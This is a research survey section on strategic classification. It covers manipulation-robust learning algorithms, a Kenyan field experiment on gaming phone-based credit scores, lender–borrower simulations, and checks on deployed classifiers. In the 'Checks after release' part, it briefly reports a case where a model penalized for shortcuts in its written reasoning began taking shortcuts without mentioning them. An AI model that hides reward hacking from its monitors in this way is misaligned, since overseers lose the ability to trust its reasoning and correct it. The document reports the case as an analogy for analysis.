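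The algorithm for strategic classification uses the model of spam in which messages change gradually with the classifier. It runs D copies of the earlier slope-estimating method in turn, and each copy learns only from its own rounds. Since one copy's regret over T/D rounds is of order (T/D)^(3/4), the total is of order D^(1/4) · T^(3/4), so the receiver needs D times as many rounds to reach the same average regret. The theorem assumes that the cost of changing a message curves upwards, so a sender who gives up at most ε must stay close to its best response, and its small deviations do little harm.

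Guarding against manipulation adds less regret in some other problems. For example, a seller can learn one buyer's fixed value by repeatedly halving the range of prices, posting a safe low price while it waits after each test. As the range narrows, the seller loses less revenue by posting the safe price. The regret is then of order log T + H log H, so patience adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. The seller also doesn't need to know γ, because it can run copies of the algorithm with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Haghtalab and colleagues don't extend this method to strategic classification, where the receiver must know how patient senders are.

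The theorem covers a single returning agent, such as a tutoring school that prepares many students for the same exam, or a population in which everyone discounts the future. As γ approaches 1, the necessary delay grows without limit, so this defence doesn't protect against a fully patient sender. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) reports that a learner that doesn't know its opponent's aims sometimes can't reach its Stackelberg payoff in any equilibrium.

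Leading isn't always worth the wait either. The mail provider can't earn more than zero by leading, because the company always earns at least as much from spam as from genuine mail. If the company leads instead, and sends two genuine mailings for every spam mailing, the provider earns ⅓ per mailing (own calculation).

In the reverse case, the agents learn and the receiver plans ahead. Shao and colleagues point out that results on repeated games don't directly apply to this case, because each new agent can reach a different set of features, so the learner's options keep changing.

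### Learning only from what the other side can't influence

If a receiver's future rules don't depend on how the sender behaves, the sender has no reason to sacrifice anything to influence them. The credit-repair firm's trick would fail if the lender chose its cut-off using a survey of unaltered scores and repayment records, along with a known limit on how much applicants can add to their scores.

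*Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) develops this idea for problems with a hidden state. One side commits to a policy, the other responds, and both then learn the state. In the paper's example, a drug company designs a clinical trial and a regulator decides whether to approve the drug. Here the company needs protection, as the side that commits first. If a third of drugs are good and both sides know it, a fully revealing trial gets a third of drugs approved. A trial that recommends every good drug and half of the bad ones gets two thirds approved, because a recommended drug is then as likely to be good as bad.

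The company doesn't know how common good drugs are, so it forecasts quality from the past record. It then picks the trial with the best worst-case outcome across all regulator responses within ε of optimal. It never looks at the regulator's past approvals.

This isn't enough if the regulator knows more than the company. It could use its knowledge after some trial designs and ignore it after others, and still have no regret in the usual sense. In effect, it would be punishing the company for an early choice. Camara and colleagues prove that no policy can protect the company against every regulator of this kind. They therefore assume low "counterfactual internal regret", which requires the regulator to use its information consistently. Any information that would show up in its behaviour under one policy counts as available to it under the others.

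The company's average regret then goes to zero if the regulator has no private information, or if the company knows that information. Otherwise a gap remains, which reflects the company's uncertainty about what the regulator knows. The proved rate is extremely slow. With two states, even with the best parameters, the bound shrinks only like T^(−1/24), so halving it takes about 17 million times as many rounds (own calculation). The bound covers the worst case over arbitrary sequences of states, and a stable environment may be much easier.

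In the table, "learner" means the side that needs protection. In every case it commits to its algorithm in advance.

| Defence | Patience of the other side | What the learner needs | Cost in learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized no-regret learning | Any | Only two possible decisions, and no private information | None |
| No swap regret, for each signal | Any | Payoffs of its own decisions, and no private information | About K times as many rounds for K decisions |
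| No regret towards acting on a lower value | Any | Its own value in each round | Seller's average excess shrinks like T^(−1/4) |
| A delay of D rounds | Limited, and usually known | A method that tolerates small deviations | Up to D times as many rounds |
| Ignoring the other side's responses | Any | The true state after every round, and an opponent who uses information consistently | Proved bound shrinks like T^(−1/24) with two states |

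## Checking a deployed classifier: experiments, simulations and warning signs

In nearly all the evidence so far, the agents' responses come from theorems or simulations. The main exception is a field experiment in Kenya, where participants could earn real money by changing how they used their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), who report it in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, know of no earlier study that trained a manipulation-aware rule and then tested it on people with a reason to game it.

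### A field experiment in Kenya

Many Kenyans borrow through apps that score them on how they use their phones. Björkegren and colleagues built a similar app, and 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi installed it for about 16 weeks. It recorded more than 1,000 indicators, such as calls, texts and battery level. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid weekly rewards instead.

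The first stage measured how hard each behaviour is to change. In control weeks, participants received a flat payment whatever they did. In other weeks, each participant got a randomly chosen offer for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. Some offers penalized the behaviour instead. Because the offers were random, differences in behaviour between the groups show how people respond to them.

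The researchers then converted these responses into costs. In their model, changing a behaviour by u from its natural level costs cu²/2, so a reward of β per unit makes it worth changing the behaviour by β/c. For texts sent, c was 0.035 (in US cents), so a reward of one cent per text should produce about 29 extra texts a week. For outgoing calls, c was 0.48, and one cent should produce about two extra calls (own calculation). Incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, and complex patterns, such as how much call lengths vary, were harder still.

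People also differed in how easily they could game. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. These differences matter more than the average response, because the constant term can correct for a shift that everyone shares. When people respond differently, someone who makes many calls may have a high income or may just be good at gaming.

In the second stage, the researchers trained rules to predict traits such as income and intelligence. The standard rule came from LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops weak predictors. The manipulation-aware rule minimized the average of

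(y − α − β·(x + shift))²,

where y is the right payment for a person, x is that person's natural behaviour, and the shift is the change that the weights β would cause. To predict income, both rules rewarded outgoing calls and penalized outgoing texts. The standard rule deducted 0.395 cents per text. The manipulation-aware rule deducted only 0.107, plus 0.121 for each text sent or received in the evening.

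Participants then received offers such as up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were high earners. Chance decided which trait the app would guess, which rule it would use and whether the participant saw the formula. Those who saw it also got a calculator with sliders that showed what different behaviour would earn. The table gives the typical error in the reward for income, in dollars:

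| | Standard rule | Manipulation-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no reason to game | 3.574 | 3.583 |
| Prediction of the cost model for a published rule | 3.672 | 3.585 |
| Measured, rule secret | 3.549 | 3.525 |
| Measured, rule published | 3.675 | 3.484 |

The standard rule was slightly better on data from control weeks, so a designer who relied on an ordinary test would have chosen it. Once participants knew the formula, the manipulation-aware rule's error was 5 per cent lower. Across all the traits tested, the 2023 version of the paper reports a 12 per cent advantage.

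A later version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), estimates how much publishing the formula reduces performance. The loss was 23 per cent for standard rules and 9.3 per cent for manipulation-aware ones. Switching to manipulation-aware rules therefore removed 59 per cent of the loss (standard error 18.7 points). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 96 per cent (own calculation), so it is fairly certain that switching reduces the loss, but uncertain by how much.

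Phone use was also a poor predictor of income, explaining less than 3 per cent of the variation. Paying everyone the same amount would have given an error of roughly $3.62 in control weeks (own calculation), so the published standard rule may have been no better than ignoring the phone data. The published income rules were tested on only 90 and 74 person-weeks. Participants who saw the standard formula made about 14 more calls a week, with a standard error of 8, whereas the cost model implies an increase of just over one (own calculation). The model's close prediction of the standard rule's error may therefore be partly due to luck.

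The experiment probably also understates how strongly real borrowers would respond. Each offer lasted a week, and the researchers designed the study to limit how much participants learned from one another. Borrowers who depend on a lender have months to experiment and can share what works.

Most lenders can't run an experiment on this scale. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, test the cheaper method of asking people how they think others would respond. The answers implied that outgoing calls are 1.4 times as costly to change as texts, while the ratio in the experiment was about 14 (own calculation). Even so, according to the cost model, a rule based on the survey would achieve about four fifths of the possible reduction in error for income, but none for intelligence.

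### Simulated lenders and borrowers

Simulations can follow a market for much longer than a field experiment can, but their results depend on the behaviour the modeller assumes. In Couto and colleagues' model of competing lenders, successful strategies spread. Qualified borrowers either apply as they are or pay 5 to look even better, and unqualified borrowers either pay 1 to fake being qualified or 5 to improve. Moderate lenders accept everyone, including fakers, while strict lenders accept only qualified borrowers who have paid to look better. A loan is worth 50 to the borrower. In the case described here, the lender gains 20 if the borrower repays and loses 50 otherwise.

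When 85 per cent of borrowers are qualified, this market ends in one of two states. In the strict state, every lender is strict, every qualified borrower pays to stand out, and fakers get no loans. In the gamed state, every lender is moderate, qualified borrowers pay nothing, and every unqualified borrower gets a loan by faking. Lenders earn 17 per applicant in the strict state and 9.5 in the gamed one (own calculation).

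Couto and colleagues started the market from many evenly spaced mixtures of strategies. The market reached the gamed state from 30 per cent of these starting points when lenders and borrowers adapted at the same speed, and from 52 per cent when lenders adapted five times as fast as borrowers.

The model's equations suggest why adapting quickly hurts lenders (own calculation). Qualified borrowers stop paying to stand out only when more than 90 per cent of lenders are moderate. Early on, before faking has spread, moderate lenders often earn more than strict ones, so lenders who adapt quickly can pass the 90 per cent mark before borrowers have adjusted. Once qualified borrowers have stopped paying to stand out, a lender that turned strict would reject all of them, so the market stays in the gamed state.

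The outcome depends heavily on whether moderate lenders can detect faking. If they can, and half of borrowers are qualified, 96 per cent of starting points lead to a state in which unqualified borrowers improve and qualified ones bear no burden. If instead strict lenders tell rejected applicants how to improve and accept those who do, the market can cycle for ever. Faking spreads while most lenders are moderate, lenders then become stricter, and borrowers go back to improving. These percentages are shares of starting points on a grid and don't estimate how likely a real market is to end up in each state.

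Real markets also have far fewer lenders than borrowers. In a 2026 follow-up, *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics*, Couto, Barsotti and Santos simulate 300 lenders and borrowers who copy more successful peers and occasionally change strategy at random. Even when moderate lenders can spot faking, a market with 10 lenders spends about 14 per cent of the time in the strict state, while one with 100 lenders spends almost none. Having fewer lenders doesn't always make the strict state more common, however. When moderate lenders can't spot faking and 80 per cent of borrowers are qualified, it is most common with about 30 lenders. A random change spreads more easily through a small group of lenders, but a small group also produces fewer random changes.

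The 14 per cent figure depends on lenders responding only weakly to differences in profit. With the parameters used, a lender that compares itself with a rival earning 15 more per applicant copies the rival only 57 per cent of the time. If one lender turns strict at random, there is therefore a 1.8 per cent chance that all ten eventually become strict, even though being strict loses money. If lenders responded five times as strongly to differences in profit, that chance would fall to about one in 940,000, and the strict state would almost disappear (own calculation). The simulation is therefore better evidence that chance can matter in a small market than of how often it does.

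### Retraining on the classifier's own labels

The discussion so far has assumed that a receiver that retrains has true labels for the new data. Labels are often expensive, so developers may let the current classifier label most of the new cases. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) shows that the classifier can then become steadily more lenient.

Xie and Zhang illustrate the mechanism with a training set of four people, two of them labeled as qualified. Four new applicants respond to the classifier, which labels them all as qualified and accepts them, although only three are qualified. The receiver adds these four labels and two made by people to the training set, which raises the share of positive labels from 50 to 70 per cent. The next classifier accepts more applicants, and the process repeats. Xie and Zhang prove that the acceptance rate rises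 every round, and that it approaches 100 per cent if people supply a small enough share of the labels.

The share of applicants who are qualified can fall while the acceptance rate rises. In this model, applicants who change their features actually improve, so a more lenient classifier gives them less reason to make the effort. In simulations with 2,000 labels from the classifier and 100 from people in each round, acceptance rose and qualification fell, both on artificial data and on data modelled on German credit records. If applicants changed their features without improving, their qualifications would stay the same, but acceptance would probably still rise, because the classifier would label everyone who crossed the boundary as qualified.

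To stop the drift, Xie and Zhang draw the labels at random, so an applicant with an estimated 70 per cent chance of being qualified gets a positive label 70 per cent of the time instead of always. This works in their model, but it doesn't correct any bias in the labels that people supply. Their proofs also assume that the classifier can fit its training data perfectly and that people label applicants who haven't yet responded to it.

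### Checks after release

Senders who respond to a classifier can distort the measurements its designer uses to check it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes an analogous case in AI training, where a run accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share taken without mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have overestimated the improvement. The penalty was not updated to reflect the new behaviour, so this case shows only the sender's side of strategic classification.

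The simplest check is to compare scores before and after release and look for **bunching**, a pile of scores just past the cut-off and a gap below it. The lender with a cut-off of 0.5 would see both. Bunching is evidence that people respond to the classifier, but their response may be harmless. At a cut-off of 0.7 the pile is just as large, but everyone in it is qualified. The check also misses people who aim imprecisely, guess at a hidden cut-off or coordinate to spread out their scores. In Kenya there was no acceptance cut-off to bunch at, because the reward rose gradually with the score.

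A designer can record the error soon after each release and again once people have had time to adapt. If the error rises between the two measurements each time, people are probably learning the new rule, although a recession could produce the same pattern in loan defaults. A few rounds of improvement are weak evidence that retraining will keep working. When Björkegren and colleagues simulated repeated retraining with the costs they had measured in Kenya, performance improved for about four rounds and then got worse. For predictions of intelligence, it ended up below where it had started. A falling error can also stop at a poor level, as it did for the lender whose retraining settled at a cut-off of 0.6.

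**Alternating parameters.** Another simulation by Björkegren and colleagues has three features, of which the first is both the most informative and the easiest to game. The standard method refits to the data that the previous rule produced:

| Rule | Weight on first feature | Squared error on training data | Squared error after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 3.04 | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Second fit | 0.06 | 3.28 | 626 |
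| Third fit | 3.11 | 0.27 | 4,332 |
| Fourth fit | 0.12 | 3.07 | 619 |
| Manipulation-aware | 0.50 | 9.16 | 1.94 |

The errors are this large because the simulation lets some agents game ten times as easily as others. Even so, each change in the weight is about as large as the one before and in the opposite direction, so the process isn't settling. A designer who looked only at the training error would see nothing alarming. Checking for alternation misses steady drift, such as the rising acceptance rate in Xie and Zhang's model. It also misses slow cycles, such as that of the lender that picked the middle of each gap, which raised its cut-off for 100 rounds before the cut-off dropped back. Weights can also swing between two closely related features while the decisions hardly change, so it helps to compare decisions on a fixed set of cases too.

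**Accuracy before and after release.** The gap between a classifier's accuracy on data from before and after release estimates the damage that responses do, and is a better guide than either figure alone. In the table above, the manipulation-aware rule has the worst training error but by far the lowest error after release. The comparison needs true labels from after release. A classifier scored against its own labels will always look accurate, and a lender that sees repayments only from the applicants it accepts can't count its wrong rejections. Exempting a randomly chosen group from the new rule helps to separate responses from other changes over time. Even perfect accuracy can hide a burden on applicants. In Couto and colleagues' strict state, lenders make no mistakes, but every qualified borrower pays to be accepted.

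**Small randomized releases.** To estimate sensitivity directly, a receiver can give random groups slightly different rules, tell each group its rule and compare how they behave. The first stage in Kenya did this one behaviour at a time and took a lot of data, almost 8,000 person-weeks. The response was clear for texts, with people sending an estimated 24.5 more for each cent of reward (standard error 3.2). For missed outgoing calls, the estimate was 1.2 (standard error 0.8), which is compatible with no response.

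The receiver should compare whole distributions of scores, because a response can leave the average unchanged. Suppose the lender gives one group a cut-off of 0.6 and another a cut-off of 0.61 (own calculation). The average score is the same in both groups because the upward and downward differences cancel out. But matching the two distributions requires moving scores by nearly 0.004 on average. Dividing that by the 0.01 difference in cut-offs gives about 0.4, the sensitivity found earlier. The sensitivity helps to predict whether retraining will settle, but only for rules near those the receiver tried and only if the loss meets the other conditions.

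A short trial also misses responses that take time to develop, and a sender who expects the trial to influence later rules can wait until it ends to respond. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who studied a phone-based lender for several months with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day.
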